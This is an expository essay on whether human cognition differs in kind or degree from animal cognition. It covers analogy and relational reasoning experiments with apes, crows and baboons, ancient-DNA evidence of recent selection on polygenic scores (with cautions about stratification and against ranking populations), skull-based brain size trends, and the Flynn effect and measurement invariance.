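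They base the case for a new system partly on LISA, a computer model of analogy that Holyoak had helped to develop. The model has to link a role to whoever currently fills it, while keeping the two separate. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for "lover" and "John" fire together, and those for "beloved" and "Mary" fire together at another time. Simpler neural networks did not do this until their design was changed. They inferred that a larger brain alone would probably not have been enough.

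This argument is weaker now. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems. GPT-3 had no special module for analogy, but its design lets every word in a text draw on any earlier one, which may help it link roles to fillers, and it had learned from human writing. The result shows that a general-purpose network can learn to reason by analogy, but not that a scaled-up chimpanzee brain would.

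### Whether animals lack the experience

Wasserman used a riddle to point out that newborn babies, like newly hatched pigeons, cannot speak, can barely move or perceive, and give no sign of reasoning about higher-order relations. Babies acquire the ability over years of rich experience, and nobody knows which experiences matter. He argued that before concluding that animals lack the ability, researchers should try giving them similar experiences.

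Penn and colleagues answered that development always depends on both genes and environment. Trainers had spent decades teaching symbols to apes, dolphins and parrots, some of which were raised as intensively as children. None had mastered grammar, and Penn and colleagues saw no sign that symbol training had made the animals better at role-based reasoning. The experience children get must therefore act on something the animals lack.

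This is a good answer to the claim that upbringing explains everything. But experience does affect how animals do on the simpler tests. Chimpanzees pass relational matching more readily after learning tokens for "same" and "different," and children under about four often need the words too. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* reports that only one of 12 apes passed at first and a few more did after changes to the procedure, and suggests that the others may have needed relevant experience. Even a clear success would not meet Penn's standard, because a broken breadstick is only out of sight, whereas gravity and beliefs can never be seen.

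Other commentators complained that no result could count against the theory. In reply, the three authors described a series of tests that an animal would pass only if they were wrong. One uses puzzles like Raven's matrices, in which a person works out how the figures in a grid change and chooses the missing one. They predicted that no animal would solve one that combined two or more relations. Another tests whether an animal that has watched someone open a box by pressing three buttons in the order 2-1-3 can open a second box by pulling three bolts in the same order. Povinelli had already run a third. His chimpanzees could sort identical-looking balls into heavy and light, but when they needed to choose a heavy ball to knock an apple loose, they did no better than chance.

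### Crows on matching and geometry

In 2015 Anna Smirnova, Wasserman and colleagues reported that two hooded crows had passed a relational matching test with pairs of items without being trained on it. The crows had learned only to match cards by color, shape or number of items. When they first saw pairs such as AA and CD, they chose the pair with the matching relation more than three-quarters of the time. Baboons find this task much harder. In 2011 Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned it, after many thousands of trials.

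The crows' success counts against the idea that animals need words or long training to match relations. It does not refute Penn, who had already pointed out that two different items still have more entropy than two identical ones. Crows may easily detect this 1-bit difference, even though it confused Fagot's baboons.

Results from a geometry test are harder to explain by variety. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2021) showed people six four-sided figures, one of which had a corner out of place. People found the odd one faster and more accurately when the figures were more regular, and squares and rectangles were easiest. French adults and kindergartners showed this effect, as did Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling. Baboons learned to find the odd one among pictures of fruit, but regularity did not help them with the figures, even after long training.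 The researchers proposed that only people describe shapes in an inner language of parallel lines, right angles and equal sides.

In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder gave a similar test to two carrion crows, which did better when the figures were more regular. If the finding is replicated in more birds, sensitivity to geometric regularity is not uniquely human. A visual system tuned to symmetry might produce the same pattern, so the finding would not show that crows have an inner language of geometry. The result is also hard to reconcile with ranking species by brain capacity alone, since baboons have more cortical neurons than crows have in the equivalent region.

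### The capacity account

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute human intelligence to a general increase in capacity rather than to a single new faculty. They argue that the human brain can store more information and pass more of it among memory, attention and learning in a given time. Every complex skill depends on these processes, so a general increase would improve every such skill. If they are right, animals will have some success at each supposedly human ability, and species will differ even on tasks that involve no special ability.

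The evidence for the second prediction is extensive. The figures below come from their review. In the oddity task, the animal or child has to pick the object that differs from the other two.

| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Oddity, trials to reach 90% correct | 203 (ages 3–5), 96 (age 6) | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 |
| Telling sequences apart, trials to reach 90% correct | 30 | Macaques 400 |
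| Learning pictures | 2,500 in 5 hours | Baboons 3,500–5,000 in 3–5 years; pigeons 1,000 in 700 sessions |

These tasks use arbitrary objects, so a special faculty for language or social life would not explain the differences. The exact ratios are less informative, because a monkey has to discover that it is in a game, while even a small child has some idea of what the adult wants.

The two accounts agree on many of the facts but interpret them differently. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that when a chimpanzee learns a token for "same," the token packs a relation into a single unit and leaves room in memory for a second relation. Penn's group also describes animals as packing relations into single units, but considers this a way of avoiding relational reasoning, because the parts of the relation are lost. To decide between the accounts, a test would have to show whether the animal can recover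 those parts, as a person who thinks of a woman as an aunt can, if asked, say whose sister she is.

In a study that supports the capacity account, people and macaques learned to touch symbols in an order that fit both a nested rule, like brackets within brackets, and a simple list. American adults, American children, and adults from an Indigenous Amazonian group tended to apply the nested rule to new symbols. Children with better working memory did so more often, and the macaques did so only after additional training. Crows later did at least as well as the macaques. In 2023 Arnaud Rey and Fagot objected that learned associations between neighboring symbols could produce the crows' sequences without a nested rule.

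### How more memory could make recursion possible

Recursion means applying a rule to its own output, as when a speaker puts one sentence inside another. Some linguists have called it the one component of language that only humans have. It is also the clearest example of how a gradual increase in capacity could produce an all-or-nothing difference.

"The mouse laughed" contains one noun and one verb. In "The mouse the chef saw laughed," a listener has to keep two nouns in mind until their verbs arrive. In "The mouse the chef the senator attacked saw laughed," the listener has to keep three. A sentence with *d* levels of embedding requires room in memory for *d* + 1 nouns. A listener with room for only one could not understand any embedding, while one with room for two could understand the first level. Most people fail to understand more than two levels, although the rule is the same at every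 level. By Adler's definitions, the ability to embed would be a superficial difference in kind, with two places in memory as the critical value.

A similar threshold applies to discovering a rule. Suppose remembering each item in a sequence takes one unit of memory, and remembering the rule "repeat AB *k* times" takes four, one each for the instruction, A, B and the number. The rule saves nothing on ABAB, which has four items, but it saves two units on ABABAB and more as the sequence grows. A learner that looks for the shortest description would memorize ABAB and find the rule only in longer sequences. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a computer model of this kind on every possible sequence and found that it could detect patterns only when it had enough memory for more than four or five items.

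The model makes it plausible that a small memory would hide an ability to find rules. But its programmers had included repetition, pairing and recursion among its basic operations, so it shows what more memory does for a learner that already has these operations. It does not show whether more memory would create them. Penn could accept the calculation and still reply that chimpanzees lack the operations.

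In 2017 Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist analysed 108 experiments with 14 species and found that people learn to tell sequences apart far faster than any other animal. Rats needed thousands of trials to perform above chance on two sequences of three items, while people were almost perfect after ten. The researchers interpret this difference in speed as a difference in kind, and propose that animals keep a fading trace of each recent event while people represent the order itself. Fading traces would often let an animal tell AB from BA, because the later item leaves a fresher trace, but the animal would do worse on longer sequences as the traces blur together. In 2023 Lind and colleagues reported that bonobos struggled to tell a yellow square followed by a blue one from the reverse order, while people learned to do so quickly.

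In *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind build a broader theory on this, in which memory for order makes planning, language and culture possible. Their proposal is simpler than Penn's because it involves only memory. The change they propose is also more than an increase in capacity, since a memory trace that lasted twice as long would still not represent order exactly. If they are right, some of the slow learning that Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to limited capacity comes from a different form of memory.

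Anatomical evidence does not yet settle the question. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and people, finds that the functions of this region at the front of the brain lie on a continuum across species, with working memory much more developed in people. But the region differs in layout as well as in size. The review also reports that working memory takes up most of the side of the region in rhesus monkeys and only the rear part in people, which leaves room for other functions.

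### Belief revision, call combinations and pretence in apes

Recent experiments have tested apes on abilities that many researchers thought only humans had. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary change their minds for good reasons. Each of its five experiments involved between 15 and 23 animals. A chimpanzee received a clue about which box held a piece of apple, chose a box, received a clue pointing to another box, and chose again. According to ScienceAlert, seeing the apple through a clear panel counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs counted as weak evidence.

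The chimpanzees generally kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker and changed it when the new clue was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief predicted. They could have done this by comparing two amounts of confidence, which Penn's theory allows. The final experiment is harder to explain that way, because the new information was about the earlier clue. For example, the experimenter showed that a stone had made the rattling noise, and the chimpanzees became more willing to switch. Considering how one fact affects the value of another comes close to reasoning about a relation between relations. This favors the capacity account, but not decisively, because the chimpanzees could also have learned that stones rattle.

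Apes do less well when they have to keep several possibilities in mind. In a task with two pairs of cups, each pair hides one piece of food. If the first cup opened is empty, its partner must contain food, so the best next choice is that partner. If the first cup contains food, the best next choice is a cup in the other pair. A perfect reasoner would never switch pairs in the first situation and always switch in the second, while choosing at random among the remaining three cups would mean switching about 67 percent of the time. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* reports that a mixed group of great apes switched 60 and 69 percent of the time, respectively. Chimpanzees in an earlier study had switched 52 and 85 percent of the time. Both groups switched more often when switching was the better choice, but neither came close to following the logic consistently.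 Either limited capacity or the lack of a logical faculty would explain this.

Two studies published in 2025 examined how wild apes combine calls. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 recordings of bonobos, noting about 300 features of the context for each. They found four combinations whose meaning depended on the meanings of their parts. In three of these, one call modified the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer." Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues recorded more than 4,300 vocalizations from 53 chimpanzees in the Taï forest, and found that 16 two-call combinations changed or extended the meaning of single calls in several ways.

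These findings count against the view that combining meanings is uniquely human. They are consistent with the view of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, who had already granted that animals have structured representations and claimed only that the role-based, nested kind is unique to people. The combinations in both studies are short, and neither study found one phrase nested inside another. Either limited capacity or a missing faculty would produce this pattern.

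In the 2026 study of pretence, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested a single animal, Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols and understood some spoken English. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them again, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that still held imaginary juice in 34 of 50 trials, when guessing would give about 25. He did about as well with imaginary grapes, choosing correctly in 31 of 45 trials. When he could choose between real and imaginary juice, he chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he probably did not believe that the empty cup was full.

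Kanzi seems to have kept track of something that he knew was not there. *Darwin's mistake* opens with a list of things that only humans do, including imagining impossible scenarios. Kanzi's performance makes that claim doubtful and supports the prediction that apes will have partial success at supposedly human abilities. But following an imaginary object does not require an analogy between roles, and because Kanzi was trained throughout his life, it is still unclear whether an ape without symbols could do the same.

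## Ancient DNA and the claim that human cognition has not changed in ten thousand years

Chimpanzees and people have evolved separately for at least six million years, but only about 350 generations separate people today from their ancestors of ten thousand years ago. Many scholars have concluded that people of different eras have the same minds and differ only in what their cultures taught them. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould said in 2000 that people had not changed biologically for 40,000 or 50,000 years and had built all of civilization with the same body and brain. If he was right, babies born to the last hunter-gatherers of Europe would, if raised today, do as well at school on average as other children.

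One reason for this view was that the time was so short. Another, given in Zimmer's *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds* (2026), was that culture changes so much faster than genes that it seemed to have taken over from biological evolution. The genetic evidence also supported this view. When selection makes a rare new mutation nearly universal, geneticists call this a sweep. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026), the Harvard geneticist David Reich explains that the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, long enough for strong selection to complete many sweeps in one group and not in the other. Yet hardly any variant is universal in one group and absent from the other.

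Some researchers already disagreed. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks and his colleagues reported in 2007 that hundreds of variants seemed to have spread through selection within the past 40,000 years. As Hawks recalls in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), they inferred that selection had recently accelerated, because the same pace over a longer period would have left many more completed sweeps. But they had to reconstruct the past from the DNA of living people alone.

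### How the study detected selection

In April 2026 Reich's laboratory published a much larger and more direct test. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people.

A variant can become more common without any selection. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Europe and came to supply 40 to 80 percent of the ancestry there, by Reich's estimate, which changed the frequency of almost every variant. Chance causes further changes in every generation. The researchers therefore asked whether the date at which people lived helps to predict how common a variant was, beyond what their genetic relatedness to everyone else in the sample already predicts. For each of 9.7 million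 variants they fitted the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

where *p* is the variant's frequency in the population a person belonged to, *t* is the date and *α* sets the overall level. The term *g* is a random deviation that tends to be similar for people who are genetically similar, so it absorbs the effects of migration and chance. The selection coefficient *s* measures a steady trend in one direction across all times and places. If the equation fits significantly better with some *s* other than zero, selection is the likely cause.

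Reich compares ancient Europe to an archipelago of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few centuries at a time. Migration is a poor explanation for a variant that slowly becomes more common within each of Britain, Hungary and Italy during periods when few newcomers arrive.

Even a small selection coefficient can substantially change a variant's frequency over ten thousand years. The model counts time in units of two generations, or 58 years, so ten thousand years is about 172 units. Outside one dense cluster of immune genes, the strongest signals had a median coefficient of 0.86 percent. Over 172 units, a coefficient of that size multiplies a variant's odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by about 4.4, which would raise a frequency of 10 percent to 33 percent. Over 45,000 years, it would raise a frequency of 1 percent to about 89 percent.

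Since Europeans and East Asians show so few differences of that size, selection cannot have been this strong and steady all along. Akbari and colleagues suggest that it often changed direction. For example, a variant that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent. They also suggest that selection intensified as people took up farming. *Humans Haven't Stopped Evolving* (Brouillette, 2026) reports that selection was stronger in the past 5,000 years than in the 5,000 before.

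The raw results overstated the evidence for selection, so the team could not use the standard cutoff for significance. Variants under selection should affect some trait more often than other variants do, so the team instead looked at the share of variants with a known link to a trait. That share rose with the strength of the selection signal until it leveled off at about five times the ordinary rate, and the team set the cutoff there. Simulated histories without directional selection did not produce this pattern.

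By this standard, 479 regions of the genome had been under selection, compared with 21 in a 2024 study. The team also estimated that at least 3,800 of the weaker signals were real, but directional selection accounted for only about 2 percent of all changes in frequency. Hawks points out that the method assumes a constant coefficient, so it probably missed cases in which selection changed strength or direction.

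This is strong evidence against Gould's claim that people had stopped evolving, at least in one part of the world, but it is not yet evidence about cognition. Variants that affect immunity were greatly overrepresented among the strongest signals of selection, while variants that affect mental and behavioral traits were not clearly overrepresented. Thousands of variants influence such traits, each so slightly that selection on the trait would hardly change the frequency of any one of them.

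### Scores for test results, schooling and income

To detect selection on traits like these, the team used polygenic scores, which are sums over many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people living today. They calculated scores for every ancient person and tested for a steady trend over time, again correcting for relatedness. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations (SD) of the score among modern people.

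| Trait in living people | Change in average score over 10,000 years (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 | 0.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 | 0.13 |
| Intelligence test scores | +0.74 | 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | 0.13 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 | 0.13 |
| Darker skin | −1.80 | 0.10 |

All of these results also held when the team used only the direction of each variant's effect, and when they checked whether variants with larger effects had larger selection coefficients. The trends in the scores for test results, schooling and income were spread so widely across the genome that the team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions before the trends disappeared.

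Most of the change came before about 2,000 years ago, with little or none since. Reich told Dwarkesh Patel that the score for test results rose fastest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at about two SD per ten thousand years. That rate would add 0.4 SD over those 2,000 years, more than half of the total. Reich had expected any selection on this score to be strongest in the last 2,000 years.

### Population structure and the checks against it

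Geneticists had reason to be suspicious because they had been wrong about a similar result before. The Harvard geneticist Sasha Gusev describes in The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* how researchers came to believe that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. Suppose northerners are taller because of their diet. Any variant that happens to be more common in the north will seem to increase height, and a score built from many such variants will show a large genetic difference that does not exist. In 2019 two teams showed that this error, called population stratification, explained all or nearly all of the height result.

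The problem is worse for cognitive traits. Gusev cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who compared ordinary estimates of genetic effects with estimates from within families. Siblings inherit different variants from the same parents, so comparisons within families remove most differences in ancestry and upbringing. About 10 percent of the ordinary estimate for height seemed to be confounding, compared with more than 60 percent for cognitive performance. Ancient DNA adds a further difficulty because archaeologists find remains from different periods in different places, so date and geography are correlated (Turkheimer 2026, *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*).

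Akbari and colleagues tested their correction on height, and the height score's very large trend over time was no longer significant. They then repeated the analysis of schooling with weights from studies of East Asians. Accidental patterns of ancestry within East Asia are unrelated to those within ancient Europe, so an error of the kind that misled the height researchers should disappear, but the trend remained. The East Asian effects correlated with the European selection coefficients so strongly that a correlation of at least that strength would arise by chance about four times in a trillion.

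The check with family data gave weaker support. Schooling was the only one of 34 traits to pass all three tests, but its *p*-values, between 0.016 and 0.029, would not be significant after correction for the number of traits tested. The family studies were small, so weak results were likely even if the effect is real. Because only schooling passed all three tests, the evidence for selection is better for the variants that predict schooling than for those that predict test scores, although the two sets overlap a great deal.

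Other researchers disagree about how much the study has established. Hawks praised its scale to Zimmer, while Gusev said that the findings "still require a leap of faith." *Humans Are Still Evolving* (Bassi, 2026) also reports Gusev's doubts about the statistical methods. The East Asian result makes it unlikely that the whole trend is an artifact of European ancestry, but it does not show that the size of the trend is right or what selection was acting on.

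### Converting the shift into test points

Dwarkesh Patel remarked that a shift of one standard deviation would take the median person to about the 85th percentile. This is true of the score but not of test results, which the score predicts only weakly. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variation in a trait, a change of Δ standard deviations in the score predicts a change of Δ × √*R*² standard deviations in the trait.

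If the score explains 5 percent of the variation in test results, its correlation with them is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. A shift of 0.74 SD in the score then predicts a rise of about 0.17 SD, or 2.5 points on a test with an SD of 15. If the score explains 10 percent, the predicted rise is about 3.5 points. Allowing for the standard error alone, the lower estimate ranges from about 1.7 to 3.3 points. With a rise of 2.5 points, the average person of ten thousand years ago would be at about the 43rd percentile today.

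This calculation assumes that the variants cause the differences they predict, that they had the same effects ten thousand years ago, and that no other variants changed the trait. If much of the score's predictive power comes from family background or ancestry, the estimate is too high.

The estimate could also be too low. Random errors in a score's weights widen the spread of scores without creating a trend over time, so a real trend looks smaller when measured in standard deviations. Suppose the variants in the score account for 20 percent of the variation in test results, but the score explains only 5 percent because of errors in its weights. The true change would then be four times as large, or about ten points. Even that would be less than the rise in average test scores in many countries during the twentieth century, which was far too fast for selection to explain.

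Alternatively, the number may not apply to the past at all. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can mask, reveal or even reverse the effect of a gene, so an effect measured in one society may not hold in another. For example, a variant that helps children sit still in class might raise their test scores today but might have been useless or harmful to a prehistoric hunter. Researchers cannot test this directly because they cannot give intelligence tests to people who lived in the Bronze Age.

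### What selection may have favored

The study does little to show which trait selection acted on. Akbari and colleagues stress that for most of the period nobody had a household income or years of schooling, and that they measured all the effects in industrialized societies. They compared variants that affect schooling through cognitive ability with those that affect it in other ways, such as persistence. Both groups had become more common, with no significant difference between them.

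The variants that predict high test scores also overlap heavily with those that protect against obesity and type 2 diabetes. Selection might have acted on metabolism and changed the cognitive score as a side effect, or the reverse. A score for brain volume showed no trend, although brain volume has a genetic correlation of 0.26 with schooling. So if selection improved cognition, it probably didn't work mainly by enlarging the brain.

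Reich suspects that selection acted on a more general trait, such as a willingness to put off rewards. He bases this partly on a 2017 report by Augustine Kong and colleagues that the schooling score had been falling in modern Iceland. Reich puts the decline at about 0.1 SD per century, some 16 times as fast as the ancient rise. The decline disappears when one accounts for women's age at first birth. Selection may therefore act on a choice between having many children early and having fewer children later with more care for each. The better choice would depend on conditions, which could explain why the score rose in one period and fell in another.

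Gusev doubts that selection caused the decline in Iceland, because the variants in a genetic score for schooling partly track social background. In family data from Tan and colleagues, variants that increase schooling had no clear relation to how many children people had, and variants that improve cognitive performance went with slightly more children. These estimates are uncertain, but they make the Icelandic decline weak evidence of a biological trend.

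*Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* (2026), a statement from the Broad Institute, with which Reich and Akbari are affiliated, says the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. That is a fair account of what the study proves. Still, selection more likely than not had some effect on cognition, since the variants influence brains today and it would be surprising if none of them had similar effects in the past. The effect was probably small, and even its direction is uncertain.

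### Why the scores cannot rank populations

The study measured change over time within one region, so it does not compare living populations. In a preprint, Alison Barton and others from the same laboratory applied the method to about 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia. Hawks reports that they found 40 variants under selection and a broadly similar pattern. Researchers do not yet have enough ancient DNA for such a study in Africa, where heat destroys DNA faster.

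Some people have used average scores to compare groups anyway. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) reports that within nine days of the study's first release in 2024, the writer Emil Kirkegaard claimed that hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. Before correction for ancestry, the score for European hunter-gatherers is about three standard deviations below the modern average, according to Reich, and the score for early farmers is close to that average.

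But such averages can mislead, because most variants in a score are only markers that people today tend to inherit together with the variant that has the effect. In a population with a different history, the same marker may accompany a different version of the gene. The weights also contain the stratification errors that Gusev describes, which add up in comparisons of whole populations.

Gusev showed that the comparisons are unstable by calculating scores for cognitive performance in five groups of living people. The European group ranked highest with weights from an ordinary study but fell to the middle with weights from family data, which put the African group highest. Changing one technical setting altered the order again. He does not think any of these rankings is correct.

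### Whether human brains shrank

Skulls provide a more direct record than polygenic scores, and some anthropologists think they show a change in the opposite direction. In 1988 Maciej Henneberg reported from more than 12,000 skulls that the space for the brain had shrunk in Europe and North Africa since the end of the Ice Age, by about a tenth in men and more in women. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues looked for changes in the trend in brain size using nearly a thousand skulls from the whole of human evolution. They found that growth sped up 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago.

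DeSilva's group proposed that people in complex societies could rely on shared knowledge and group decisions, and so needed less brain tissue. They drew a parallel with ants, in which colony size and division of labor can affect workers' brain size. Their theory implies selection for smaller brains at about the time the genetic score for test results was rising fastest, according to the ancient DNA.

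Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that the data could not support such a precise date. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 came from the period that mattered most. Those 23 were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalyzed the data and found no change in brain size over the past 30,000 years. DeSilva's group maintained in 2023 that brains had shrunk but treated the timing and the cause as open questions.

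The criticism of the 3,000-year date is convincing, but it does less to weaken the claim that brains shrank at some point after the Ice Age, because Henneberg had far more skulls from the relevant period. But bodies also became smaller in many places, and smaller people tend to have smaller brains. The score for brain volume shows no trend, which is some evidence against strong selection for smaller brains in West Eurasia, though that score is based on fewer people than the one for schooling and could miss a modest effect.

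Even if brains did shrink, the effect on cognition would be small. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and test scores in living people. If that correlation is causal, a loss of 100 cubic centimeters in men's brains, a little less than one SD, would predict a drop of about three test points. That would roughly cancel the gain that the polygenic score predicts. Both estimates assume that relationships measured in living people also held in ancient people.

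### A sudden or gradual origin of modern behavior

Gould was referring to an earlier supposed turning point when he wrote of 50,000 years. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that people began to behave in a fully modern way about 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and carefully made bone tools became common and people spread out of Africa. Human skulls had looked modern for much longer, so he proposed that a genetic change had reorganized the brain, perhaps by making complex language possible. If so, people who looked like us may have differed from us in kind until quite recently.

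Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that Klein's revolution reflected the record in Europe, where modern people arrived late and brought their whole way of life with them. In Africa, they found that blades, pigments, bone tools, fishing and long-distance exchange appeared at different times and in different places, some more than 200,000 years ago.

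Later finds have mostly supported them. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, people were using pigments and bringing in obsidian from tens of kilometers away by about 300,000 years ago. People made shell beads in Morocco more than 140,000 years ago and engraved patterns on ocher at Blombos Cave in South Africa more than 70,000 years ago. Klein considered the early evidence too rare and scattered to show fully modern minds. But such evidence would also be rare if small groups with the same abilities kept inventing things and losing them again.

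Genetic evidence counts against the simplest version of Klein's theory. If one mutation had made people modern 50,000 years ago, it should have spread to everyone, and nearly all living people would share a recent common ancestor at the place in the genome where the mutation occurred. Reich told Dwarkesh Patel that Swapan Mallick and colleagues looked for such a place in 2016 and found none with a shared ancestor more recent than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago. Some of the lineages that led to living people, including those of the Khoisan of southern Africa, began to separate 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. Since people from all of these lineages can do whatever modern life requires, Reich thinks the necessary abilities may have existed when these lineages began to separate.

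The brain could still have changed afterward. Many variants could have shifted slightly in frequency, as they did in West Eurasia after the Ice Age, without leaving the traces of a sweep. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that human brains had reached their present size by 300,000 years ago but became rounder only gradually, reaching their present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows how the change in shape affected thinking. Its slow pace fits McBrearty and Brooks's account better than Klein's, and makes a gradual change in ability more likely than a sudden difference in kind.

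## The rise in intelligence test scores in the twentieth century

During the twentieth century, average intelligence test scores in many countries rose by about two or three points every decade. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist and moral philosopher in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. Genetic change may have raised scores in Europe by two or three points over ten thousand years.

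The rise was easy to miss because test publishers reset the average score to 100 whenever they revised a test. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods Flynn used to find it. In the first, the same people take an old and a new version of a test. If they average 106 on the old version and 100 on the new one, the people whose results set the new standard must have outperformed those whose results set the old one. This method can go wrong when the publisher changes the questions. In the second, people of the same age take an unchanged test in different years. This can go wrong when the later sample comes from a different part of the population.

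Armies that test nearly every young man largely avoid the second problem. In the Netherlands, the average score of 18-year-old men on Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out how the figures in a grid change, rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. Flynn points out in *What Is Intelligence?* that people do best on this test at about 18, so these men did not outscore their fathers simply by maturing earlier.

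*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, gives the best overall estimate. It combines 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Fluid tests, such as Raven's, require reasoning about unfamiliar material, while crystallized tests, such as vocabulary, draw on what a person has learned. The last column below shows the total gain over eighty years at each rate.

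| Kind of test | Gain per year (points) | Gain over 80 years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 33 |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 24 |
| Full test | 0.28 | 22 |
| Crystallized | 0.21 | 17 |

Adults gained more than children, and the gains became smaller in recent decades.

### Why 76 points did not mean disability

At three points a decade, scores rise by 24 points in eighty years. The average person at the start would score 76 by the standards at the end. If the spread of scores was the same, about 34 percent of people at the start would have scored below 70, the usual cutoff for intellectual disability, compared with about 2 percent now. According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that the average American of 1932 would score 80 by later standards, with nearly a quarter of the population "deficient."

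Hardly anyone believes that the average adult of the 1930s was intellectually disabled, and Flynn did not believe it either. Neuroanthropology's *The Flynn Effect* (2008) quotes him asking why people do not have to make allowances for their parents' limitations. A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires both a low score and trouble with everyday tasks, such as handling money or holding a job without help. The average adult of the 1930s ran a farm or worked in a factory, kept household accounts and brought up children.

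The pattern of scores also doesn't fit the idea that earlier generations were intellectually disabled. Flynn reported in Cato Unbound that American children gained almost 18 points on the Wechsler test between 1947 and 2002. They gained 24 points on Similarities, which has questions such as what dogs and rabbits have in common, but only 2 on Information, which tests general knowledge. By the standards of 2002, the average child of 1947 would score 76 on Similarities and 98 on Information. Within a generation, children who do badly on one test usually do badly on the other. If the two correlate at 0.65, children today who score 76 on Similarities will average about 84 on Information. Information is an extreme case, since scores on crystallized tests, which measure acquired knowledge, rose substantially overall, but a general disability would have lowered both scores.

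The rise in scores was probably not uniform. In Denmark, the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among low scorers, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review. A uniform rise would also imply strangely few high scorers in the past. About one person in 740 now scores above 145, but with an average of 76, only about one in half a million would have. Germany would then have had little more than a hundred such people in the 1920s, when physicists there were developing quantum mechanics.

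### Measurement invariance

Two generations can be compared by their test scores only if people of equal ability get the same score on average in both. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. Suppose a vocabulary test from 1954 includes words that later went out of use. A recruit in 2010 would then score lower than an equally able recruit in 1960. The test could still rank the recruits of 2010 against one another, but comparing their average with the 1960 average would be misleading.

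Researchers can check for invariance with a slightly fuller version of the model behind the general factor. A person's score on test *i* is

*τ*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*g* + a remainder

where *g* is general ability, *λ*<sub>i</sub> is the test's loading and *τ*<sub>i</sub> is the average score of people at the zero point of *g*. Invariance requires each test to have the same *τ* and *λ* in both generations. A rise of Δ*g* in general ability must then raise the average on test *i* by exactly *λ*<sub>i</sub>Δ*g*, so tests with equal loadings must show equal gains.

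Similarities and Information are both good measures of the general factor. Suppose each has a loading of 0.8 on it. The 24-point gain on Similarities would then imply that general ability rose by 30 points, while the 2-point gain on Information would imply a rise of 2.5. No single rise in general ability fits both gains, so at least one of the tests must have become easier or harder for people of the same general ability.

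In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) formally checked five sets of tests for measurement invariance between generations. Three were Dutch, including an adult intelligence test given in 1967 and 1999, and the other two were reanalyses of earlier work. Invariance did not hold. Some subtests, but not all, were biased by the same amount at every level of ability.

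Later studies have mostly agreed. The Norwegian armed forces have given recruits the same test of figure matrices, word similarities and arithmetic since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that a change in general ability explained neither the rise in scores up to 1993 nor the later fall. Matrices accounted for most of the rise, and word similarities and arithmetic for most of the fall.

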